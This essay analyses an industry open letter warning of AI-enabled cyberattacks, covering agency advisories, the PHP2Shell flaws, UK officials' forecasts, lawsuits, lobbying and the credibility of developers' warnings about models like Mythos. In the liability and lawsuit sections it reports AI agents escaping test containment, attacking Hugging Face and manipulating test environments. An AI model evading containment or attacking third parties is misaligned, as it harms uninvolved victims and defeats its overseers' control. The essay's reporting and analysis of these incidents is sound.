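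This is a clear case of people using AI to prepare attacks on the kind of organization the signatories were worried about. The agencies called it "not a theoretical risk", but judged that the attackers were probably studying targets and refining their methods for later disruption. They did not report that any plant had stopped. A summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI also distinguishes the activity from "confirmed destructive attacks". Axios had separately mentioned an attack on US water systems with a script apparently written by AI, which would be a more direct example if the attribution is right.

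The methods described in the advisory are not very sophisticated. The flaws were already known, the library is public, and weak passwords are an old problem. AI mattered because it reduced the expertise and time needed to combine them. The advisory therefore supports the prediction of more widespread attacks better than the prediction of more sophisticated ones. The evidence for more widespread attacks would be stronger if the agencies had stated how many controllers the attackers reached, or whether that number was growing.

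### The PHP flaws in October

Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers noticed several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, the security firm Calif, one of the companies OpenAI had given credits in April, developed working attacks with the help of AI. Old weaknesses had become dangerous, much as the signatories feared, but Calif told PHP's maintainers, and the biggest web hosts received fixes before the public did.

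Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement on October 21, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said his agency had expected attackers to move much faster. The scare still led Japanese banks and airlines to take services offline.

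In SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said that many attempts, a working exploit on one server and a successful mass attack were "three different things". There was plenty of evidence of attempts. By October 26, one research lab had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, and 171 of those addresses had moved from probing to sending code.

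Much of this data comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers put online to attract attackers. A simple decoy only imitates a vulnerable server. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes suspicious requests that reached such decoys about 16 hours before the patch, and states that no attack on them could have succeeded. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity ran real, unpatched PHP on decoys and recorded 35 cases in which attackers gained the ability to run commands, which proved that the flaws were usable in practice. But Karimi had deliberately made the servers easy targets, so the result doesn't show that the attacks would work reliably elsewhere.

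The security firm Trail of Bits had a more dependable attack, which its chief executive described as working on ordinary servers under load, but the firm kept it private. Matt Suiche, a researcher at the startup Tolmo, said his team had built an exploit in less than a day. Skilled teams could evidently exploit the flaws, but there was no sign by October 26 that criminals had done so on a large scale. Sophos, a signatory, wrote that day that the flaws had not yet become the mass event many had braced for. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said the industry had spent the week "throwing their token budgets" at the flaws, and that the answer on reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was still "a firm 'No.'"

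This counts somewhat against the idea that AI quickly lets anyone exploit any known flaw. It is weaker evidence against the letter's forecast, because defenders did much of what the signatories had asked for. Whittaker credits the coordinated release of the fixes and luck, since these flaws were hard to exploit. The outcome could have been very different if a flaw had been easier to exploit or if criminals had found it first.

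The danger also continued after October. In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw. If PHP is interrupted while replacing a visitor's stored session data, an attacker who controls the new data could run code on the server. On December 3, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted.

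### What British officials reported in the autumn

The NCSC's annual review addressed whether the predicted attacks had arrived. Martin (2026) reported on November 3, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that officials saw a surge in the number of flaws software makers were finding, but experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

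It makes sense that discovery would rise first, since software makers can use AI to search their own code and fix flaws before attackers know about them. The British government did the same in a trial and found hundreds of possible security problems in its own systems. But the NCSC noted that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had patches. Patches also reveal flaws to attackers, so a surge in patches could lead to a surge in attacks on organizations that are slow to install them, such as utilities and hospitals.

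Horne expected such a surge, warning of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. His warning agrees with the signatories' forecast but can't confirm it, because it is also a forecast. The Five Eyes agencies gave a timeframe of months in June, as did the signatories in August and Horne in November, and the deadline will never pass if each new warning extends it.

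The NCSC's dated predictions are more cautious. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June the NCSC expected attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. In November, the NCSC thought it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicted such attacks "within two years". If the NCSC's timing is right, the signatories were right about the trend but expected some of the attacks they feared most too soon.

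In early December the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its title refers to what models can do, which test results had already shown to be increasing quickly. The November finding that discovery of vulnerabilities had surged but exploitation had not yet followed is still more relevant to the number of attacks. However, three months is a short time, and victims often report breaches late or not at all.

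### Why it is hard to attribute an attack to AI

A victim usually sees only what arrives at its servers, and an attack looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. OffSeq identified one of the PHP tools because the tool put its name into every request. OffSeq also saw a single address try requests of many sizes within two minutes. That shows automation, but hackers have used automated scripts for decades, so it doesn't show that a model chose the targets or wrote the script.

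The speed of the attacks is equally ambiguous evidence of AI use. Amazon found attempts to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the patches. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or discovered the flaws independently. The traffic Amazon recorded would look the same in either case. AI may well have helped with independent discovery, since it had helped Calif find the flaws, but attackers who stole the details would not have needed it.

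Investigators sometimes can't tell which flaw an intruder used. On October 23, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws. Two days later it withdrew the statement because it could not confirm how the attackers first got in. Working out whether AI was involved would have been harder.

Even when investigators recover a script, signs that AI wrote it are weak evidence that the attacker needed AI. Programmers of all kinds now write code with AI, and an experienced hacker might use it only to save time. The signatories' phrase "AI-enabled" covers both that hacker and a beginner who could not have attacked anyone without AI, though only the beginner adds to the number of capable attackers.

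The company that runs a model is best placed to see how attackers use it. Anthropic could describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in 2025 because the group was working through its service. Nobody has comparable records when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. As those models improve, more AI-enabled attacks may go unseen by AI companies, and official counts could miss much of the increase that the signatories predicted.

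## The objection that the companies are serving themselves

Critics accused the companies behind the letter of advertising their products, dodging blame for their own failures, asking governments for help while fighting regulation, and speaking up too late. They often combined these accusations, but each depends on different evidence. Many signatories do profit when organizations worry about cyberattacks. But the letter would be a poor way to escape legal liability, and California has already used OpenAI's earlier warnings against the company in a lawsuit. The charge of hypocrisy over regulation fits some leading signatories much better than others, because Anthropic and OpenAI's president have funded opposite sides of the American fight over AI rules.

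### Selling security

In Engadget, Washenko compared the letter to a "somber, fear-mongering commercial" for AI products that protect against AI attacks. Gil (2026) similarly wrote in Gizmodo that the signatories' main solution was, "unsurprisingly, more AI".

Chris Hughes of Noma Security told Alger that many signatories are cloud providers, frontier AI companies and security vendors, whose sales rise when businesses make security a priority. OpenAI's fuller list of signatories supports this, since at least 35 of its 128 names are companies whose main business is security. But the list also includes Visa, General Motors, Uber and several banks, which mostly buy security. They may want safer suppliers, though a general rise in security spending is a cost to them.

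The critics are partly right about the letter. Giving AI to more defenders is one of its three principles, and in their closing appeal the signatories mention it before they mention fixing weaknesses. But Gil's summary leaves out most of the advice to ordinary organizations, which can remove excessive permissions or put protections around an unpatched system without buying an AI model. When the signatories do recommend AI to these organizations, they suggest cheaper models for most of the work. The AI companies sell those too, but a letter written only to advertise would probably have recommended the expensive ones.

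1Password is a clearer example of a company selling its products. In response to the appeal, it promoted integrations that, according to TechInformed, let AI agents use systems without exposing the underlying passwords or keys. These are useful to a software company that runs coding agents, but a water utility whose pump controller still has its factory password needs something much simpler.

Many of the practitioners who commented on the letter also have products to sell. John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells automated remediation for connected devices, called such remediation the "only viable countermeasure" and wanted it funded urgently. Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio, which sells decoys that trap intruders inside a network, recommended engaging attackers "bot-on-bot inside the perimeter". Randolph Barr of Cequence Security, which monitors bots and the interfaces that programs use to communicate,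 recommended monitoring both. If a commercial interest were enough to dismiss the letter, it would also be enough to dismiss Gallagher and Hughes, but not Washenko, who is a journalist, or Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation and sells no security products.

The companies' financial interest in AI doesn't make the letter's warning false. Government testers with nothing to sell have confirmed much of what the signatories believe about AI's hacking abilities, so the signatories' motives matter less on that point. Their motives matter more when they recommend remedies, because a company that sells AI has a reason to put it ahead of duller measures such as taking controllers off the internet.

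Several of the harshest critics believed the warning anyway. Gallagher said that the "core point remains", and Jake Williams, a faculty member at IANS, told CPO Magazine that such messages combine "real world threat and hype". Hughes expected widespread AI-enabled attacks soon but doubted that an appeal would change much. He thought businesses would keep putting speed and revenue ahead of security until the market or regulators gave them a reason to stop.

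### Changing the subject from the companies' own failures

Gallagher suspected that the letter was "self-serving PR", and perhaps an attempt to shift liability in advance from AI developers to "the organizations about to be attacked". He said that a company invites cynicism when it releases ever more capable models while warning that only months remain to prevent disaster, and compared this to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers".

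The arsonist comparison is unfair in one respect, because an arsonist wants the fire and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. The signatories' forecast is also about attacks by other people. OpenAI is more like a fireworks manufacturer that sells extinguishers after a fire in its own warehouse. People could reasonably buy its defensive products and still ask about the attack on Hugging Face.

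Williams made a more specific accusation. He pointed out that the major AI companies had recently failed to contain their own agents, and saw the letter as "shifting the narrative" from "we screwed up" to the idea that AI-powered break-ins are inevitable and nothing can be done about them. He didn't believe this himself, but thought the companies wanted readers to.

Williams is right that the letter omits the companies' own failures, which are relevant to its subject. CPO Magazine noted that better guardrails and monitoring by the developers and their testing partners could have contained every such incident so far. Yet the signatories address most of their requests to others. CPO Magazine thought that OpenAI did "not spare itself from scrutiny", because the signatories also call on frontier AI companies to act. But those actions are mostly ways to help others, and promising them does not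 acknowledge the companies' own failures.

The rest of the accusation doesn't fit the text. The signatories treat more attacks as certain, but they say defenders can make the digital world "much more secure" if they act decisively, and most of the letter recommends actions. OpenAI had also published a long report on its own failures the day before, so it wasn't hiding them.

Williams' description better fits OpenAI's response when California sued it in November. The company said the state was suing over something that "every major AI lab" faced, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That response does present one company's failure as a general problem, but it is also partly true, since Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents.

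### Who answers for an agent's break-in

Nobody can sue an AI agent or send it to prison, so a court has to decide which person or company is responsible for what it did. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorization. A criminal who tells an agent to break into a hospital clearly meets that requirement. Intent is much harder to show when an agent escapes from a test and attacks a company nobody had chosen as a target. The Act lets some victims sue for their losses, but not over negligently designed software.

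The victim of an escaped agent might therefore sue for negligence under state law instead. The victim would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the loss. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but the victim must still prove negligence.

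The law is less settled for the attacks that the signatories predict, in which a stranger uses someone else's model. The stranger is liable, but may be anonymous or abroad. Patients whose records were stolen might sue the hospital for careless security, and the hospital might try to sue the model's developer. Gallagher's suspicion makes some sense here, because a hospital that ignored a famous public warning would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

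But an open letter is not a contract, and it can't take away a hospital's right to sue. A warning is also evidence of what the company that issued it knew, so if OpenAI wanted to avoid liability, it took a risk by announcing that models like its own would soon make attacks far more common.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates the risk, because on the state's account the company's long history of warnings makes its conduct worse. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, after an investigation he had announced in September. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI warned of AI-fueled cyberattacks for almost ten years and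 assured the public that it had strong safeguards, while going ahead with tests it had reason to think its protections could not contain.

The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public material and redacted documents. The state still has to prove these allegations.

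OpenAI says it has been transparent. In its reply, it cited its technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organizations and the safeguards it has since added.

The financial penalties could be small. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. The state could argue for a much higher count, such as one violation for each person whom OpenAI misled. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Court orders on how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than the money.

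The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* also describes a group of attorneys general who contend that the breach showed a failure to test responsibly. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over harms the state attributes to ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's claims include negligence and strict liability, the second of which would make OpenAI responsible even if it had been careful. Neither Florida nor California is addressing who should pay when a criminal uses a released model to attack a hospital.

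Dana Simberkoff of the data security company AvePoint told Alger she would want several safeguards in place before anyone tested such systems against real infrastructure, including an independent review, monitoring by a separate team, mandatory reporting, and a liability model that doesn't leave "the affected third party carrying the risk". The signatories could have included a promise about liability. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to compensate anyone their test agents harmed, Gallagher's suspicion would have been much harder to sustain.

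### Asking for help while fighting rules

JB Branch of Public Citizen said Big Tech can't "fight tooth and nail against meaningful regulation, and then cry for help". He accused the companies of spending millions on lobbyists to weaken or block guardrails that could make the world safer.

He is right about the millions, as the table of six companies' federal lobbying spending shows. The 2025 figures for the four largest come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. For two of them, the table also includes a higher count that the campaign group Issue One published and Raw Story reported. The 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and, for Amazon, Quartz (2026).

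| Company | On OpenAI's list of 128 names? | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | $26.3 million | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | Yes, as AWS | $17.9 million | $4.36 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | Yes, as Google | $13.1 or $16.6 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | Yes | $9.4 or $10.1 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | Yes | $3.1 million | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | Yes | Nearly $3 million | $1.2 million |

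The two counts for Alphabet may differ because it files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube, as Fortune (2026) notes. Meta accounts for more than a third of the 2025 total in both counts. Branch named Meta among "these same companies" now issuing the warning, but Meta had not signed the letter.

The AI companies' spending on lobbying kept rising around the time of the letter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Companies also lobby through trade groups, so their own spending doesn't account for all of their influence. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the US Chamber of Commerce hired 91 people to lobby on AI in 2025, more than any single company, while Microsoft hired 63.

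These figures don't show what the lobbyists asked for, because federal disclosures list topics and bills but companies don't have to say which side they took. Much of the money also had little to do with AI safety. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) lists tax, digital trade and software patents among Microsoft's topics. Anthropic lobbied on export controls in the quarter when the government used them to block its models, but those controls are not the kind of guardrail Branch had in mind.

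The companies' positions on particular bills are better evidence, and those positions differ. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from Congress, and Google also objected. Anthropic, after winning changes to the text, said that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic endorsed a narrower California bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

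Also in 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supported the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it publicly, and the Senate removed the provision.

The split is even clearer in election spending. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI president Greg Brockman is among the funders of Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as a single national framework that would override state laws. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which favors more oversight, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations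 in Congress* (Earle, 2026). It gave half of that in late July, a month before the letter.

The two sides opposed each other in a New York congressional primary, in which Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI regulation bill, ran and lost. Groups linked to Anthropic supported Bores, and Leading the Future attacked him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the rival networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million in all primaries.

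Branch's charge is therefore strongest against Brockman, who argued publicly for urgent action on cyber defense while funding a campaign against state AI rules. Brockman could reply that a national framework is still regulation, but until Congress passes one, blocking state laws leaves companies with fewer rules. The money was also his own, not OpenAI's. The charge has some force against Google, Microsoft and Amazon if the report about the ten-year ban is right. It is weak against Anthropic, and Branch offered no evidence about the banks, insurers and security companies that make up much of the list.

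Anthropic faces a different accusation of self-interest. Some members of Congress suspect it of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to its own advantage, for example by burdening smaller rivals. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Earle. Regulation can have that effect, but by this reasoning critics can call an AI company selfish whether it opposes regulation or supports it. A better test is what a particular rule would do and who would pay for it.

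The signatories avoided the subject of AI regulation, neither asking for it nor opposing it. OpenAI and Anthropic were so far apart that the signatories might not have agreed on anything stronger. Branch's call for binding rules is based on how serious the threat is, so it doesn't depend on proving hypocrisy.

### Whether the warning came too late

Washenko called the letter "too little too late". In her view, AI companies should have warned the public before their agents proved able to manipulate test environments, and before hackers used public chatbots against governments.

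OpenAI, at least, had given earlier warnings. It launched its trusted access program in February and published a plan for cyber defense in April, more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face. VPNCentral's *OpenAI releases five-point plan to strengthen AI-powered cyber defense* describes the strategy as "controlled acceleration", or getting advanced tools to trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. If California is right, OpenAI's warnings go back almost a decade.

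Williams had the opposite complaint, that a "seemingly unending reiteration of warnings about impending doom isn't helping". In his view, people who understand the danger have already heard the message, and "yet another scare blog" won't convince the rest.

The charge of lateness is more convincing when applied to OpenAI's handling of its own agents. Despite years of warnings about AI-enabled attacks, its staff let the cyber evaluation continue after the alert in June. California also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped.

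Hospital equipment can take more than a year to patch, so a warning that attacks would spread within months came late for hospitals, no matter who issued it. A joint appeal in April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulated attack, would have given them four more months.

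## Whether to believe AI developers who warn about their own systems

The argument over the letter was part of an older one about whether outsiders should believe companies that call their own products dangerous. The answer depends on what the company is claiming. Government testers have confirmed much of what OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 about their models' hacking skills. Outsiders have a much harder time checking how carefully the companies work, and nobody can confirm a forecast in advance. Sceptics mostly question the companies' motives, which cannot be measured by testing a model.

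### Why sceptics discount the warnings

A company that calls its model dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful. If a model can find flaws that experts missed for decades, banks will want it to check their software and investors will want shares in its developer. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused his main rival, Anthropic, of "fear-based marketing" in its presentation of its Mythos model.

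OpenAI had faced the same charge in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI at the time.

A warning can work as marketing even if the company means it. Big Think, introducing an interview with Karen Hao, who wrote a critical history of OpenAI, said the company's founding mission may have reflected real fear but also helped to win over employees, investors and the public. Malek Ben Sliman, who lectures on marketing at Columbia Business School, thought Anthropic had been true to its values in limiting access to Mythos. He also called the decision "a great marketing and advertising tool" in CBS News' *Anthropic's Mythos AI can spot weaknesses in almost every computer on earth*. This is the most plausible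 version of the argument, but it weakens the warning least, because a warning that sells products can still be true.

Other critics pointed to the timing. Peter Garraghan of the AI security company Mindgard told CBS in April that he suspected a marketing ploy, perhaps ahead of a share sale. In early June, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had filed preliminary applications to sell shares. Both soon suggested ways for the whole industry to slow down. Gary Marcus, an academic who often criticizes AI hype, thought this looked like "pre-IPO marketing" aimed at a public backlash, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, a report in The Star from the news agency AFP.

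Anthropic's warnings continued after its share sale, which suggests that the sale was not the main reason for them. Its shares were already trading when Amodei published a plan on November 30 for laws that would slow his own company and its rivals. However, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that cites Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors may like talk of restraint after a sale as well as before it. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price only the week before.

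David Sacks, a tech entrepreneur who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win rules that would sideline its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same. Their argument depends on rules costing small companies a larger share of their revenue. If a law required every developer to spend $20 million a year on testing, a company with $20 billion in sales would spend a thousandth of its revenue, while a start-up with $30 million in sales would spend two thirds. Such a law is easier to pass when the public is frightened.

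A company with that motive could still be right about the danger. A drug company might support strict testing because it keeps rivals out of the market, but some untested drugs might still be poisonous.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objects to which dangers the companies choose to warn about. She argues that the real danger is already "in the present", in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. Her objection is stronger against warnings about self-improving AI than against warnings about hacking, because attackers already use AI.

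Others say that a company that believed its own warnings would stop. The campaign group Stop AI calls the companies' commitments empty words. Sacks argued in September that the companies could slow down whenever they liked. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, Bolt (2026) summed up his argument as saying that they don't need "Washington's permission".

Anthropic answers that a company that stops alone lets its competitors take the lead. In June it proposed a temporary suspension of frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star notes that few people expect anyone to meet that condition soon. Anthropic's guidelines, revised in February, have one column for what it rules out unilaterally and another for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't rule out alone.

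This answer is coherent. If five companies are racing and the most careful one drops out, the dangerous model arrives almost as soon and the careful company has no say in how. But a company that cared only about money would also keep going and could give the same explanation, so staying in the race is almost no evidence of what a developer believes. Choosing to do something costly, such as holding back a finished model, is better evidence.

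### Why defenders want developers to speak

Developers are the first to learn what their systems can do. For several weeks before April 7, only Anthropic and some of its partners knew what Mythos Preview could do. If developers kept quiet until outsiders had their own evidence, everyone else would lose that time to prepare. Governments are also slow to act. Amodei makes this point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares them to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

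Defenders also think that developers have a duty to disclose what they know, even if they stand to gain from it. A carmaker that discovers its brakes fail in the rain should tell drivers, even if it also sells replacement brakes. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha rejects the idea that Amodei stokes fear to protect Anthropic's market position, and thinks he feels "a genuine obligation" to describe what is coming.

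A duty to warn explains why a developer speaks out, but it doesn't justify what the developer releases afterwards. In the carmaker comparison, a warning wouldn't satisfy anyone if the company went on selling the same car.

Warning about its own systems can also hurt a developer. In June, the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after Anthropic first released a Mythos-class model to the public. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos and had reportedly heard from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, whose company had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Some researchers feared that AI companies would now remove abilities that defenders rely on.

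The episode is weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than it looks. A loss shows what a company believes only if the company knowingly accepted it, and Anthropic probably didn't expect its government to block two products. The immediate cause was also Amazon's discovery, not anything Anthropic had warned about, though two months of publicity about Mythos is unlikely to have reassured officials. Anthropic's decision in April to keep Mythos Preview off general sale is better evidence because it was voluntary, although approved organizations could still pay to use the model after their free credits ran out.

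### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic announced on April 7 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". The company did not plan to make the model generally available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested it in Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. In one experiment, they asked models to write working attacks for flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had since fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

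The flaws that Anthropic could describe publicly varied in severity. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take it over. The researchers thought a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg would be hard to use in a real attack. But Mythos Preview also wrote an attack that gave a stranger complete control of a server running FreeBSD, another operating system.

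Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99 percent of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet. That was responsible, but it meant outsiders had to take the total largely on trust. The number of severe flaws was also partly a projection. Reviewers hired by Anthropic had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated how many severe flaws there would be if the remaining reports held up equally well. But Anthropic sends its highest-severity reports to reviewers first, so those 198 may not be typical.

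The researchers acknowledged that some of their claims were "difficult to verify" and published hashes so that people could check them later. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash, but anyone who later receives the document can repeat the calculation and see whether the hashes match. Anthropic promised to publish each hashed document no more than 135 days after it reported the flaw to the software's maker. For any flaw it had reported by April 7, the deadline was no later than August 20, a week before the letter.

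A matching hash proves that Anthropic already had the document in April, but someone still has to test whether the flaw is serious. A few dozen hashes also can't establish that there are thousands of flaws.

### OpenAI's own restricted models

OpenAI was restricting its own cyber models when Altman criticized Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that OpenAI had chosen a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber, while Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. Both companies gave congressional staff classified briefings on what their models could do.

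In May, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A person familiar with the model considered it roughly equal to Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports a similar result on benchmarks.

The restrictions tightened in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, after it reached "critical" hacking abilities in safety tests. Vetted defenders could apply for GPT-5.6-Cyber, in Daybreak's higher tier, which answered 95 percent of requests for advanced security work, compared with 2 percent for the version in the lower tier and 1.5 percent for the ordinary model. The letter appeared on OpenAI's website 17 days later.

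Altman had objected to how Anthropic presented Mythos, not to limits on access, so none of this makes him simply a hypocrite. He had also written that month that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports. But the letter is at least as open to his criticism as the Mythos announcement was, because it predicts a surge in attacks without giving data, whereas Anthropic described particular flaws and published test results.

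OpenAI's decision to restrict access to a model of similar ability is also some evidence that Anthropic had described a real danger, because OpenAI would have had little reason to do this if Altman had thought Mythos was mostly hype. A determined sceptic could answer that OpenAI had seen how well secrecy worked as advertising and copied it. Independent tests are the best way to decide between these explanations.

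### What the British testers found

The AI Security Institute had been running cyber tests on models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier ones. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, which required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

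Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial site, getting stuck in the ordinary computer systems before it reached the industrial ones.

By May, a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show reliably which company was ahead, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The improvement over older models is clearer, because it also appears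 in the average number of steps and in the separate puzzles.

These results support Anthropic's main claim, that Mythos Preview was much better at attacks than earlier models. They also show that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was small or brief. AISI did not check whether the model had found flaws in every major operating system. Its simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that AISI's remit also did not include examining Anthropic's motives.

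Not all governments had this kind of evidence. *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders from the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026), based its warning on AISI's tests. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre told a parliamentary committee that it had reviewed the technical material Anthropic published, according to an editorial in The Irish Times. The centre concluded that the capabilities appeared to be a significant change. Its experts could judge whether Anthropic's account was plausible, but their review was not independent confirmation because it relied on Anthropic's evidence.

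### Which claims outsiders can check

The table compares four ways of checking what a developer says about its own systems.

| Evidence | What it can help check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of models | What a model can do under test conditions | How many attackers will use it, and what its developer believes |
| Joint statements by security agencies | Whether officials with access to secret intelligence share the concern | Whether their reasons are good, if they don't publish them |
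| Outside investigations of incidents | What happened, as far as the company's records show | Incidents that the company hasn't disclosed |
| Evaluators inside companies | Whether staff follow the safety practices the company describes | Whether the company will act on criticism |

Repeated tests can also help with forecasts. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would take models from one-hour tasks to tasks of almost three hours, and the second to tasks of almost six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

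AISI's trend supports developers who say that AI abilities are changing within months. But AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and it does not treat the trend as a prediction. It also measures models rather than attackers.

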